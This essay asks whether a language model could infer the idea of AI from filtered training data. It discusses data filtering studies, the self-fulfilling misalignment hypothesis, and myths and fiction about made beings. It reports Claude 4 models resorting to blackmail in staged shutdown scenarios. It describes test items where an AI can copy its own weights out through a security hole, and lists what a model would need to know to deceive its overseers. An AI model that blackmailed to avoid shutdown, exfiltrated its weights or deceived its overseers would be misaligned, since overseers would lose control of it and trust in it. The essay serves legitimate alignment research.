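# Can a language model work out the idea of artificial intelligence from text that never discusses it?

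## What would it mean for a model to work out the idea of AI for itself?

A language model is a computer program that produces text and learns its abilities from text such as books, web pages, program code and archives. A good deal of that text is about artificial intelligence (AI), the field that builds such programs. Some researchers now remove the text about AI before they train a model. Their filters may also remove some fiction, especially stories about evil machines. But legends of statues that come to life, philosophy of mind, computer science and neuroscience are separate subjects, and together they contain most of the parts of the idea of an artificial mind. Could a model trained on these subjects put the parts together and arrive at the idea of AI, even if nothing in its training discussed it? Nobody appears to have published a test of exactly this question. There are experiments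 on related questions and a number of arguments, but judging them requires knowing how a model learns and what "the idea of AI" covers.

### How a language model learns

Ordinary software follows instructions that a programmer wrote. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than a hundred experts, explains that the systems behind today's chatbots are made differently. Developers build a network of simple connected units, pass very large amounts of data through it, and let an automatic procedure adjust the connections until the network does its task well. The resulting model can also handle examples that weren't in its data. For example, a model trained on enough 19th-century romantic English poetry can recognise a new poem in that style and write another.

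During pretraining, a language model learns to predict text one token, or roughly word-sized piece, at a time. The text it learns from is called the pretraining corpus. At each point, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and training then adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. In symbols, training lowers the sum of −log p(token | the tokens before it) over the whole corpus. This formula has no term for whether a passage is true or whether it concerns the model itself, so training treats a line from a robot story the same way as a line from a robotics manual.

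Pretraining produces a base model, which only continues text. Šekrst (2026) notes in *Who Put the I in AI?* that it may follow a question with another question, because questions often appear one after another in its corpus. A second phase, post-training, turns the base model into an assistant. Developers first continue the next-token training on a small set of written dialogues in which an assistant answers questions well. Then people compare pairs of answers, and the developers adjust the model towards the kind that people prefer.

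Post-training uses far less text than pretraining. For Olmo 3, a family of models whose developers publish the whole training recipe, *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) gives 5.93 trillion tokens of pretraining and 45 billion of post-training, which is less than one per cent as much. Between the two is a stage called midtraining, for which the OLMo Team (2025), in *Olmo 3*, used 100 billion tokens of selected text. About one per cent of those tokens came from a collection of instructions with model answers, so a model can be trained on assistant-style text before post-training begins.

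Developers tell a model what it is mostly in that last, small portion. Šekrst counted the phrase "as an AI language model" in several corpora. It never occurs in the Pile, a corpus of some 383 billion tokens from before chatbot transcripts were common. In Dolma, a later and larger corpus, it occurs 0.28 times per billion tokens. In the dialogues used to fine-tune the model OLMo 2, it occurs between 2,400 and 2,900 times per billion. Ordinary post-training therefore teaches a model the idea of AI even if developers have filtered that idea out of the pretraining corpus.

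### What a filter does

To filter a corpus is to remove the text on a chosen topic before training starts. A modern corpus holds hundreds of millions of documents at the least, so no team can read it, and the sorting has to be automatic. O'Brien and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, wanted a model without knowledge that could help someone build a biological weapon. Their filter has two steps. A blocklist, here a list of terms such as "pathogen", picks out every document that contains one of them. Those documents go on to a classifier, a small language model that the team had trained on examples labelled by experts, and the classifier gives each one a probability of being on the unwanted topic. Documents above a threshold go; the rest return to the corpus. The classifier step cost under one per cent of the computing power that the training itself took. (A cruder filter stops after the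 blocklist and deletes everything that matches.)

Recall and precision measure how good a filter is. Recall is the share of target documents that the filter catches, and precision is the share of caught documents that are targets. Raising one tends to lower the other. For example, adding "robot" to a blocklist will catch more AI news, but it will also catch the instructions for a robotic lawnmower.

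Such filters can work well. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), at the AI company Anthropic, removed harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and trained models from scratch on the remaining text. This cut accuracy on a test of harmful knowledge by 33 per cent relative to chance, while the models kept their useful abilities. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens rather than whole documents, using medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. For their largest models, the effect on medical text was equivalent to a 7,000-fold reduction in computing power, and it grew with model size.

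These results may not carry over to the idea of AI. Much of competence in medicine or weapons is knowledge of particular facts, such as which drug, what dose or which strain, and a model cannot learn a dose from a novel. An artificial mind, by contrast, is a concept with links to many other subjects, and a person can at least imagine reaching it by thinking.

### Why anyone removes text about AI

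One motive is the suspicion that models imitate the AIs they learn about. This hypothesis is called self-fulfilling misalignment, where "misalignment" means that an AI system pursues aims its makers did not want. Its best-known statement is *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models*, by Alexander Turner, a Google DeepMind researcher who writes as TurnTrout (2025). He argues that training a powerful model to predict essays which say that powerful models will have bad goals makes it more likely to take on bad goals. The mechanism is ordinary prediction. Once post-training or a prompt has cast the model as an AI, the most likely continuation is whatever AIs do in the training corpus, where they often scheme. One obvious remedy is to reduce that part of the corpus. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Alignment Pretraining*, comparing a model trained on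 filtered text with a matching model trained on unfiltered text. Their blocklist covered evil machines in science fiction as well as general discussion of AI.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports results that fit the hypothesis. Anthropic's Claude 4 models had sometimes resorted to blackmail in staged scenarios where engineers were about to shut them down. The researchers think the safety training had not covered such situations, so the models fell back on expectations from pretraining, most likely from science fiction. In one scenario, the model behaved worse when the AI in it had a name other than Claude. Further training on invented stories about well-behaved AIs, together with documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. This is decent evidence that stories about AI can change a model's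 behaviour. But the researchers added text rather than removing it, so their results provide little evidence about what happens when text is missing.

Opinions differ on the size of the effect. Turner calls the hypothesis still "pretty hypothetical" in Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks pretraining has a minor influence on a model's alignment compared with post-training. Some of the bad examples may also be outside text about AI. Turner's post describes an analysis that traced a model's stated preference for staying in operation to the training documents that had most encouraged it. The top document was a script with HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The second, as a reader pointed out, was a passage about an exhausted man, close to dying of thirst, facing a snake, and a filter for AI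 text would not remove it.

The other motive is to keep certain knowledge from the model. *The case for removing AI alignment and ML from the training dataset*, a 2023 blog post, lists what a model would have to know to deceive its overseers: that it is an AI model in training, how the training works, how training differs from later use, what the overseers look for, and what their tools can detect. The post argues that removing documents containing this information would make deception much harder while reducing the model's general ability only slightly. Its author guesses that about 80 per cent of this material comes from two sources, the main online forums on AI safety and the machine-learning papers on the big preprint server.

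The same post concedes that a very capable system might infer the rest. It says such a system could in principle derive most of this knowledge from a corpus the size of the internet, but certainly not from a small or irrelevant one. Whether a model could work out the idea then depends on how relevant the remaining text is.

How much it matters that a model infers what was filtered out depends on why the text was filtered. If the aim was to stop the model from behaving like the villains in that text, Turner suspects that little would be lost, though he says somebody should test this. A model can guess what was removed without imitating it, just as a person can deduce that crime novels exist without becoming a murderer. If the aim was to keep the model ignorant of its own situation, the filter fails once the model works out the idea of AI.

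### Three ideas under one name

"The idea of AI" covers at least three ideas, and a model could have one of them without the others. The oldest is the made being, an artificial creature that acts with a purpose. A reader needs only this idea to understand a sentence like "The clay servant went on carrying water until it had flooded the house, since nobody had told it to stop." A model that continues the story sensibly, by having the master word his next order more carefully, has a working grasp of this idea.

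The model may still lack the idea of a reasoning machine, a device that thinks by calculating: "Set the wheels to the premises, turn the crank, and the engine will show whether the conclusion follows." The clay servant moves because of a charm or a breath, not calculation, and nothing in the story suggests that wheels could do the same work.

The idea of a learned language machine is further off still. This is a program that gains its abilities by fitting itself to text: "Nobody gave the program a single rule of grammar; it adjusted itself to a library until it could carry on any page in it." This idea describes language models, and nearly everything on the 2023 post's list of dangerous knowledge presupposes it. Training, deployment and oversight don't apply to a clay servant. So even if a filtered model understands golems well, that isn't evidence that it is close to understanding systems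 like itself.

A model could have all three ideas and still not believe "I am such a thing". Šekrst uses John Perry's example, well known to philosophers, of a shopper who knows that someone with a torn sack of sugar is making a mess in the supermarket but doesn't know that he is that person. No further description of the messy shopper would be enough, because he would still have to identify himself as that man.

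Base models can write about AIs without identifying themselves as AIs. Šekrst put questions such as "Are you conscious?" to Pythia-410M, a model trained on the Pile, in several framings. Of 42,500 continuations, 62 contained a first-person statement of being an AI, and on inspection all 62 were accidents of phrasing. The base version of OLMo 2, trained on a more recent corpus, mentioned AIs in the third person in 29 per cent of its continuations, so it clearly had the idea. In three out of four cases where it wrote "I" as an AI, it did so because the prompt had asked for a story about a chatbot. Before post-training, it made about one first-person statement of being an AI for every fifteen third-person mentions of AIs; afterwards, it made about two for every one. Even the post-trained model described a human day in 24 of the 25 diary entries that Šekrst asked it to write as itself. These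 models have at most 1.4 billion weights, and larger ones may differ.

Researchers call a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances situational awareness. *Me, Myself, and AI* introduced a test of it with more than 13,000 questions, some of which require a model to recognise its own writing or to tell an evaluation from real use. All sixteen models in the original study beat chance, but they had advantages that a filtered model lacks, chiefly training data full of text about language models.

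### What counts as working it out

If a filtered model writes something sensible about a machine that learned to talk from books, this could have come about in three ways.

A document that discusses AI may have slipped through the filter. If the 80 per cent guess is close to right, a filter that drops only the forums and the preprints leaves a fifth of the material in place. Even a far better filter will miss the obituary of an engineer who "built a program that taught itself to finish sentences". This is leakage, and a model that gets the idea from leaked text has learned it in the usual way, by reading about it.

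The prompt may instead have supplied the idea. A question like "What might a program want, if it had learned to speak from text?" contains most of the answer. Models are good at using information in the prompt, whether or not their training data was filtered. The models in *Deep Ignorance* lacked knowledge of dangerous biology but could still use it when it appeared in the prompt, for instance through a search tool.

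The remaining possibility is reconstruction. A workable criterion for it is that the model uses the idea correctly in new cases and that no document in the corpus or the prompt states it.

The "new cases" requirement rules out a phrase that is right only by luck. Someone who understands the idea of a machine that learns language from text can say that it would repeat a mistake found in every book it learned from, that it would have no information about the telephone if those books stopped in 1850, and that copying all its numbers into a second machine would produce two that talk alike. None of these answers is a stock sentence from a robot story. A base model does not reliably answer questions, so one has to look for these answers in its continuations or in the probabilities it assigns to rival sentences.

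The other half, that no document states the idea, is harder to satisfy. A golem legend and a lecture on computability may both stay in the corpus, because each states only part of the idea. A document which says that a machine could learn to speak by adjusting itself to books states the whole idea, even if it never uses the words "artificial intelligence". Some documents are harder to classify, such as a tale about a brass head that repeats the sermons it has heard and one day delivers a new one. A researcher has to decide what counts as stating the whole idea, preferably before looking at what the model wrote. Careful test design can make it more probable that no document states the idea, but never quite certain, because the corpus contains hundreds of millions of documents.

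This raises two questions that need different kinds of evidence. Can a model assemble the idea of AI from its parts when no document has already done so? If it can, is it possible to remove those parts too without losing a large share of what anyone would want a model to know?

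## What does a real AI filter remove, and what does it leave?

Testing whether a model can put together the idea of AI from its parts requires a model that has read the parts but not the idea. The filtered model that Tice and colleagues trained alongside an unfiltered twin looks like a good candidate, although they designed its filter for another purpose, to test the hypothesis of self-fulfilling misalignment. The details of the filter determine what the model could still learn about artificial minds.

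### The two models

Both models have 6.9 billion weights, which is small for a language model today. The team pretrained them on 500 billion tokens of DCLM, an English web corpus. Midtraining added 50 billion tokens of longer documents and selected web text, including a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions that got the models used to the format of the later tests.

The filter flagged 9.30 per cent of the pretraining data and 7.88 per cent of the midtraining data. The team replaced the flagged documents with repeats of randomly chosen documents that had passed. The filtered model therefore also had 500 billion tokens of pretraining, though only 453.5 billion of them were distinct. Without the repeats, it would have had less training than its twin, and this alone could have changed its behaviour.

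A full training run cost roughly $35,000 in computing time, and the team trained each model once. Two runs on the same data can turn out differently because they start from different random numbers. The team cites other work suggesting that such differences are small, but couldn't afford the repeat runs needed to check.

### Nine lists of words

The filter is a blocklist and uses no classifier. Tice and colleagues wrote its 685 terms by hand, in nine categories, and searched the full text of every document for them, ignoring case.

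| Category | Terms | Examples | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| General AI terms | 151 | LLM, RLHF, transformer | One term removes the document |
| Science-fiction agents | 32 | HAL 9000, Skynet, GLaDOS | One term removes the document |
| AI safety organisations | 29 | MIRI, Redwood Research | One term removes the document |
| AI companies | 9 | OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind | One term removes the document |
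| Intelligent entities | 128 | AI, robot, autonomous system | Counts only with a term from one of the categories below |
| Negative verbs | 172 | kills, manipulates, deceives | Counts only with an entity |
| Negative adjectives | 112 | dangerous, misaligned, evil | Counts only with an entity |
| Negative nouns | 19 | goals, consciousness | Counts only with an entity |
| Existential-risk terms | 33 | existential risk, extinction | Counts only with an entity |

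(An LLM is a large language model. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the kind of post-training in which people compare answers.)

The first four categories follow an instant rule, which removes any document that contains one of their 221 terms. The other five follow a two-stage rule, which removes any document that contains both a word for an intelligent entity and one of 336 words for something bad. The team added the two-stage rule to catch stories about machines that behave badly.

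The two-stage rule only checks that both words appear. The team mentions no limit on the distance between them, and the rule doesn't require the machine to be the one doing the bad deed. A report on a robot football tournament would match because it contains "robot" and "goals". So would an article warning that avian influenza, which vets abbreviate to AI, is dangerous. Longer texts are also more likely to match. A novel that mentions a robot once will almost certainly mention something dangerous somewhere, whereas a ten-line product description may not.

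The two-stage rule caught most of the removed documents, and the general AI terms caught the next largest share. The single terms that matched most often were technical ones such as "machine learning" and "neural networks". The removed text was mainly about science, software, biology and ecology, and the military and government. Biology is surprising here, and false matches like the bird flu article may partly explain it.

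To tune the lists, the team labelled 529 documents by hand. In 230 of them, AIs or other intelligent non-human beings were in conflict with people. The team aimed to catch all 230 while removing less than a tenth of the training data. They accepted many false matches to do this, and they think a filter this crude would probably not suit a commercial model. They don't report what share of the removed documents were about AI.

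The filter caught all 230 labelled documents, but it could still miss a lot of text about AI. The labelled documents came mostly from collections of AI safety writing and from web pages that contained science-fiction terms, so a word search was likely to find them. A filter will also do better on the documents used to tune it than on new ones. Even on a fresh random sample, catching 230 out of 230 would be compatible with a true miss rate of about 1.3 per cent. If a corpus held five billion tokens about AI, a miss rate of one per cent would leave 50 million, or several hundred books' worth.

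### Five documents

Some invented documents help show what the rules remove and what they keep. The team's paper gives only a few example terms for each category and points to the project's repository for the full lists, so the outcome for some of these documents depends on whether a particular word is listed.

A golem legend might include the sentence "The rabbi forgot to take the word from the clay man's mouth, and that night it kills two people in the market." "Kills" is one of the filter's negative verbs, so the filter removes the legend if its list of 128 entities includes "golem" or "clay man", and keeps it if the list covers only machines. Either is possible, since the team describes its target as intelligent non-human entities in general.

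This story about a friendly robot passes the filter because it contains an entity, the robot, but nothing negative: "The robot kept the lighthouse lamp burning, and the fishermen's children brought it oil at Christmas." A single mention of the dangerous rocks below the lighthouse would get the story removed, even though the robot would be just as friendly.

The filter removes a page on electrical equipment that includes the sentence "The transformer brings the voltage down from 11,000 to 400 volts before the current reaches the street." The word "transformer" is on the instant list because it is also the name of the type of network behind most language models. The actual search pattern may be narrower than the example in the paper, but if it isn't, the filter removed a good deal of electrical engineering along with the AI papers.

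The filter also removes a philosophy essay containing the question "If a robot winced and complained exactly as we do, could we deny it consciousness?", although the essay has no hostile machine in it. The team treats "consciousness" as a negative noun, presumably because stories in which a machine becomes conscious tend to end badly. The essay would probably have stayed if it had been about a man made of tin instead of a robot.

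The last document is a lecture on Turing machines, the simple imaginary computers that Alan Turing used to define calculation. It explains that "the machine reads one square of the tape, writes a symbol, moves one step and looks up what to do next." The lecture contains none of the example terms, so it passes the filter unless "Turing machine" is one of the 151 general AI terms. That is possible, because writing about AI often mentions Turing.

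The filter keeps the lighthouse story, which contains a complete made being, the oldest form of the idea of AI, and removes the page on voltages, which contains nothing of the idea. These errors matter little for the team's purpose, since they wanted to remove threatening machines and could accept losing some electrical engineering, but they matter a good deal for a test of reconstruction, which needs text without the idea.

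More importantly, the lists treat "AI" itself as only an entity word, so a document that uses it can pass if it is cheerful and avoids the technical vocabulary. "Our new oven uses AI to learn how brown you like your bread" contains none of the team's examples of instant terms, and nothing negative. From enough sentences like this, a model could learn that AI exists, runs inside machines and adapts to what it is given. The team describes the filter as removing most AI discourse while "preserving basic AI knowledge", so they weren't trying to produce a model with no exposure to the idea.

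The filter also removes an unpleasant robot and keeps a pleasant one, so the filtered corpus has less text about artificial minds and portrays them more favorably.

### How the filtered model behaved

The main test has 4,174 questions. Each describes a situation in which an AI has to choose between two actions, and the misaligned action would help an AI with almost any goal of its own. In one question, the AI finds a security hole that would let it copy its own weights to an outside server, and it can either use the hole or report it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the questions from texts on AI safety, basing 2,671 on articles, essays and podcasts and 1,503 on a textbook.

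Before post-training, the unfiltered model chose the misaligned action in 45 per cent of the article-based questions, and the filtered model chose it in 31 per cent. On the textbook-based questions, the figures were 40 and 22 per cent. The standard errors across eight versions of the prompt were one to two points.

The filter reduced general ability only slightly. After post-training, the unfiltered model averaged 0.49 on seven standard tests and the filtered one 0.48. Both scored 0.53 on MMLU, a broad exam of factual knowledge. The largest drop, from 0.33 to 0.28, was on a test of how well a model handles the individual letters in words.

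It is less clear why the filtered model made better choices. A model choosing at random between two options would pick the misaligned one half the time, so the unfiltered model's 45 per cent is close to chance. Small models also tend to favour an option because of its position, and the unfiltered model did so more than the others. The team asked every question with the options in both orders, which cancels this bias but pulls the result towards 50 per cent.

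By a rough calculation, position could account for perhaps four of the fourteen points on the article-based questions, so most of the difference probably comes from the text. Suppose a model picks the first option in a share *b* of cases regardless of content, and otherwise behaves like the filtered model. Its misaligned share is then 0.5*b* + 0.31(1 − *b*), and it picks the first option 0.5 + 0.5*b* of the time. For most of the team's prompts, the first-option rate was between 40 and 60 per cent. At 60 per cent, *b* is 0.2 and the misaligned share is about 35 per cent, compared with 31 per cent for the filtered model.

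But the filtered model was trained on less text about AI, and that text was friendlier. The comparison can't separate the effects of these two differences, so it doesn't show whether a model trained without any mention of AI would have behaved like the filtered model.

After post-training, the word "AI" still seemed to have different associations for the two models. When the prompt contained only instructions for answering, the unfiltered model chose the misaligned action in 35 per cent of the article-based questions and the filtered model in 31 per cent. When the team added "You are an AI assistant", the unfiltered model's rate rose to 41 per cent, while the filtered model's stayed at 31. On the textbook-based questions, the unfiltered model's rate rose from 29 to 39 per cent and the filtered model's from 25 to 26. Being told it was an AI apparently made the unfiltered model behave worse,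 as the hypothesis of self-fulfilling misalignment predicts.

This result comes from one pair of training runs, and an earlier result from the same project didn't hold up. In a December 2025 post, Tice and colleagues reported that further harmless training returned the unfiltered model to its old misalignment rate, while the filtered model held steady. The pattern disappeared when they repeated the experiment with about a hundred times more data, and they concluded they had mostly been "reading tea leaves".

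### Does the filtered model know what AI is?

The misalignment test can't settle this question because its prompts supply the idea of AI. Every prompt for the base models begins with the statement that the model is an artificial intelligence, and many of the questions also mention developers, training data or weights. A model can answer well without understanding these words, since ordinary text about honest and dishonest employees can teach it to choose "report the vulnerability" over "exploit the vulnerability".

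The closest thing to a test of knowledge is a personality questionnaire of about 8,000 multiple-choice items, which the models also answered in the role of an AI. One item is about whether it is all right to destroy somebody's business in revenge. The filtered model scored higher than the unfiltered one on unpleasant traits such as psychopathy. Its scores on these traits, and on ordinary ones such as agreeableness, were also closer to the result of random choice. Tice and colleagues think the filtered model probably had a poor understanding of how an AI system should behave.

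That would fit a model to which "AI" means very little. But on the misalignment questions the filtered model was further from random choice than its twin, and ignorance alone doesn't explain that. Perhaps the filter weakened both the expectation that AIs scheme and the expectation that AI assistants are polite. The first may matter more for questions about stolen weights, and the second for questions about revenge. Expectations about how an AI behaves are also different from knowledge of what an AI is, just as a person can know what a notary does without having an opinion on whether notaries are agreeable.

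The team's statements about the model's knowledge are expectations rather than measurements. Besides the remark about basic AI knowledge, the paper describes the filtered model as "likely ignorant" of the considerations around deceptive AI, since it had seen almost nothing about AIs in high-stakes situations. The two statements are compatible, because a model can know that AI exists without having read about scheming. In an online discussion of the work by Tice and colleagues, a commenter argued that filtering could backfire, because most of the information about whether an AI's action is good or bad is in the text about AI. One of the team replied that they didn't expect to recommend such filtering. He expected it to make models much worse at reasoning about AI, which would be a loss if people wanted their help with safety research or policy.

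Only tests of the base model can show what it learned from the filtered corpus, so testing the post-trained version wouldn't help much. All the models went through the same post-training, on 2.15 million conversations. About 302,000 of these came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, so the post-training data very probably included many statements by an AI about itself.

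Anyone can examine that base model. Geodesic Research, the group behind the study, lists versions from before and after midtraining, along with the post-trained ones, on its *Alignment Pretraining Model Suite* page. The results there cover misalignment and general ability, and neither they nor the paper's own tests measure what the filtered model knows about AI. The group's later agenda addresses a different problem, how to make models that stay aligned through reinforcement learning.

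An easy first test would be to compare the two base models on MMLU's machine learning questions, which would show how much technical knowledge the filter removed. Machine learning is one of MMLU's 57 subjects, but the team has published only the overall score. The format suits these models, since Geodesic Research warns that they follow instructions badly and do best on structured tests. The results would be weaker evidence about whether a model has the idea of artificial intelligence, because somebody can understand what a learning machine is and still fail an exam question about it.

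A small amount of text about AI can also have a large effect. In another experiment, Tice and colleagues trained the filtered base model on a billion more tokens, half of them from invented documents about AIs that behave well. These documents made up about 0.1 per cent of the model's total training data, yet its misaligned choices fell from 31 to 3 per cent on the article-based questions. On the textbook-based questions, for which the team had written no matching documents, they fell from 22 to 1.5 per cent. Stray sentences in a web corpus will have less effect than documents written for the purpose and placed at the end of training, but even a fraction of a per cent of surviving AI text may be too much to ignore.

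This would make a knowledge test on the filtered model hard to interpret. If the model understood AI, the simplest explanation would be that it had read about AI in the friendly text that the filter let through. If it didn't, the filter might have removed some of the parts it needed to work out the idea, such as the essay on robots and consciousness. A test of reconstruction needs almost the opposite filter, one that removes the oven advertisement and keeps the golem and the essay.

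## How much of the idea is already in stories, myths and philosophy of mind?

A model trained only on text that passed that opposite filter would see no documents about AI, but it would still read golem legends, *Frankenstein* and several centuries of argument about whether a machine could think. How much of the idea of AI would it get from these, and how much would it still have to work out?

### Artificial servants

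Homer's *Iliad* already describes artificial servants. The goddess Thetis visits Hephaestus, the smith of the gods, to ask for armour for her son Achilles, and finds him working on twenty tripods with golden wheels. They will roll into the gods' assembly when he wishes and roll home afterwards. As he limps over to meet her, golden attendants in the shape of young women hold him up. They have understanding, speech and strength, and are skilled at handiwork. When he starts on the armour, he tells his bellows to work, and they blow harder or more gently as he needs.

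This short episode contains nearly the whole idea of a made being. Each device has a maker and a job, and the devices with harder jobs have more of a mind. The tripods only have to travel, while the attendants understand and talk. Aristotle drew the economic conclusion in the *Politics*, in the fourth century BC. He wrote that if tools could do their own work on command, like the tripods of Hephaestus, master craftsmen would need no assistants and masters would need no slaves.

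Homer doesn't explain how Hephaestus did it, and scholars disagree about whether a Greek audience would have expected an explanation. The historian Adrienne Mayor (2019) points out that ancient poets described such beings as "made, not born". She takes this to mean that people thought of them as products of technology, built by a craftsman with ordinary tools, rather than as things brought to life by magic. The reviewer of her book *Gods and Robots* in Bryn Mawr Classical Review (2019) thinks audiences probably understood Homer's devices as magical, since Greeks at least sometimes regarded Hephaestus as a magician.

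The reviewer puts the disagreement in terms of black boxes. A car engine is a black box to most drivers, who can't say how it works but assume that a mechanic could, whereas nobody could ever explain a divine mystery. If the texts present the golden attendants as a black box, they suggest to a model that there is a method for making minds and that somebody could learn it. If the texts present them as magic, the model learns only that gods can do such things.

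The best evidence for a method is Talos, a bronze giant who guards Crete. In Apollonius Rhodius's *Argonautica*, from the third century BC, he walks round the island three times a day and throws rocks at ships that try to land. His body is invulnerable except for a vein under thin skin at his ankle. The Economist's *Mechanical beasts and where to find them* retells a version in which Hephaestus designed him to protect King Minos's realm, and the sorceress Medea stops him by removing a bronze rivet from his ankle, which drains the fluid that keeps him alive. Even the sceptical reviewer accepts that this looks mechanical. Greek readers could imagine how somebody might build Talos, although they couldn't have built him themselves.

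But Apollonius also makes Talos the last of a bronze race of men who sprang from ash trees, which would mean he was born. The Cultural Me's *The duality of Talos in Apollonius of Rhodes's Argonautica* notes that the Greek phrase usually translated as "the man of bronze" contains the adjective "bronze" but no word for "man". A corpus would hold all of these versions and the arguments about them. A model would learn that there are stories of artificial guards with a weak point, and that people disagree about what such a guard is.

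### Orders in words

The golem of Jewish legend, a figure of earth or clay that a learned man brings to life, adds the idea that language controls the made being. In *The Golem in Berlin*, Peter Schäfer traces the method to the *Book of Creation*, a mystical text that derives the whole world from ten numbers and the twenty-two letters of the Hebrew alphabet. Anyone who combines them correctly can make a person. In the twelfth and thirteenth centuries, Jewish pietists in the Rhineland wrote long tables of the combinations. They shaped a figure from unworked soil and recited the combinations over it in the right order, then in reverse to return it to the earth.

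Modern readers notice that this resembles running a program because they already know about programs. The body does nothing by itself, a sequence of symbols makes it act, and one mistake in the sequence spoils the result. The pietists thought the letters were holy, and nothing in their tables suggests that a sequence of symbols without God's name in it could have the same effect.

In later legends the golem has practical work to do. Rabbi Loew of Prague, who died in 1609, is supposed to have made one to defend the city's Jews from persecution. According to *The Golem of Prague*, from the Jewish Museum in Prague, he put a parchment with the name of God in its mouth, or wrote *emet* ("truth") on its forehead. The legend also includes a way to shut the golem down. When it grew violent one Sabbath evening, the rabbi rubbed out the first letter, which left *met* ("death"), and it collapsed.

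The reasons for the violence vary. EBSCO's *Golem (Jewish folklore)* describes versions in which the golem rampages after a rejection, becomes less obedient with each use, or always obeys but follows its orders literally. In the last kind, the golem causes harm because its master is so sure of his power that he words his orders carelessly.

Goethe's poem *The Sorcerer's Apprentice* (1797) has the same plot with a broom. The apprentice enchants it to carry water, can't stop it, and floods the house. Schäfer calls the poem a direct descendant of a story in which the rabbi's wife has the golem do her housework. That seems doubtful, because the Greek satirist Lucian told a version with a pestle in the second century AD. Lucian's apprentice tries to stop the pestle by chopping it in half, but both halves then carry water.

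A reader can learn from such stories that a servant may do great harm without ill will, because the order left out something the person giving it took for granted. The servant doesn't have to be artificial. King Midas asks that everything he touches turn to gold, and then can't eat. In W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw" (1902), a couple wish for two hundred pounds and receive it as compensation for the death of their son. The *Thousand and One Nights* adds the problem of containment. A fisherman opens a jar and frees a jinni who has sworn to kill whoever lets him out. The fisherman survives by saying he can't believe that anyone so large ever fitted inside. The jinni climbs back in to prove it, and the fisherman seals the jar.

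### Servants with aims of their own

In the older legends, the golem wants nothing, but Schäfer describes later tales in which it becomes conscious, asks to go to school or falls in love. As it becomes more human, it becomes a more impressive servant but is less willing to obey.

Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818) is about a creature of this kind. Victor Frankenstein assembles it from dead bodies, brings it to life and runs away from it in disgust. It later asks him for a companion, and he begins to make one but tears it apart. The creature then kills Victor's bride. It has ordinary wants, such as company and kindness, which Victor refuses to meet. He never gave it a task, so it isn't acting on a misunderstood order.

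In Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, the artificial workers are a commercial product. The play introduced the word "robot", from a Czech word for forced labour, although its robots are made of living tissue, not metal. Domin, who runs the factory, says that making artificial workers is the same as making gasoline motors, and that a working machine shouldn't play the piano or feel happy. According to Seton Hill University's *RUR*, old Rossum wanted to copy a human being in every detail, whereas young Rossum threw out whatever wasn't needed for work. The robots remember everything and think of nothing new, which is also a common complaint about language models. Ada Lovelace made a similar one about a calculating engine in 1843.

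In Čapek's play *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, the robots eventually kill everyone except one man. According to the preface to the English version, they should have spared the company's physicist instead. Their bodies will wear out, and they don't know how to make more robots. The play therefore includes mass production, the replacement of workers, rebellion and the extinction of humanity, but no computer.

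History books describe much the same rebellion with human beings on both sides. In 73 BC, gladiators led by Spartacus broke out of a training school at Capua and raised an army that beat several Roman forces before Crassus defeated it two years later. The Romans depended on slaves for much of their work and had trained these men to fight, but the training hadn't given them their masters' aims. A model could learn from Roman history why a capable and unwilling servant is dangerous. It would have to get the idea of an artificial servant from somewhere else, though Aristotle had already mentioned slaves and self-moving tools in the same sentence.

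### Machines that outgrow people

Samuel Butler reached the idea of superior machines by a different route, Darwin's theory of evolution. According to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, the young Englishman got hold of *On the Origin of Species* soon after arriving in New Zealand. In 1863, under the name Cellarius, he sent a letter titled *Darwin Among the Machines* to The Press, a newspaper in Christchurch. In it he treats machines as a new kingdom of life that is evolving far faster than plants or animals. His example is the pocket watch, which he says descends from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century and might one day drive clocks to extinction.

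In Butler's account, people select machines by keeping and improving the useful ones, which has the same effect on machines as natural selection has on animals. We also keep giving machines more "self-regulating, self-acting power", which he expects to be for them what intellect has been for us. In this way, he writes, "we are ourselves creating our own successors". He thinks people will then live as horses and dogs do now, and be treated well because the machines will need somebody to feed them, repair them and help them reproduce.

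In Butler's letter, people lose control because looking after machines is in their interest each day, and more and more people spend their lives doing it. The machines never give orders or use force. Butler ends by calling on people to destroy every machine, and says that if this is impossible, it only proves that their servitude has begun.

The letter became "The Book of the Machines" in Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), according to Osborne's *In New Zealand, the young Samuel Butler suggests the Darwinian rise*. There Butler extends the argument to consciousness. He argues that machines may have very little of it now, but molluscs also have very little, and the ancestors of conscious animals once had none. The people of Erewhon find this so convincing that they destroy every machine invented in the previous 271 years.

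Unlike Čapek and Shelley, Butler explains how a machine could develop abilities that nobody planned. But his machines improve only from one generation to the next; an individual watch, for example, doesn't learn from its errors.

### Telling a machine from a person

In several of these texts, conversation separates a person from an imitation. According to the Talmud, a rabbi made a man and sent him to a colleague, Rabbi Zeira. Zeira spoke to the man, got no reply, and told him to return to his dust (Moshe Idel's translation, in UMass Boston's *Practical Kabbalah*).

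René Descartes turned this kind of check into an argument in the *Discourse on the Method* (1637). He writes that if machines looked and moved like us, two tests would still expose them, one of language and one of action. The University of Pittsburgh's *Descartes's two tests for mind (and especially for animal mind)* distinguishes a rough statement of the language test from a careful one. The rough statement is that machines could never use words as we do. In the careful one, a machine might well produce words, and even words that suit what happens to it, such as asking what you want when you touch it in one place and crying out in pain when you touch it in another. But it could never arrange its words in enough different ways to reply to whatever anybody said, as even the dullest person can.

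Descartes argued that a machine needs a particular arrangement of its parts for each thing it does. Life, including conversation, presents too many different situations for any machine to have an arrangement for each, whereas reason is a universal instrument that works in all of them. He concluded that anything that can answer sensibly on any subject must have reason and so can't be a mere machine, though he claimed only that such a machine was impossible for practical purposes, because nobody could fit in enough arrangements.

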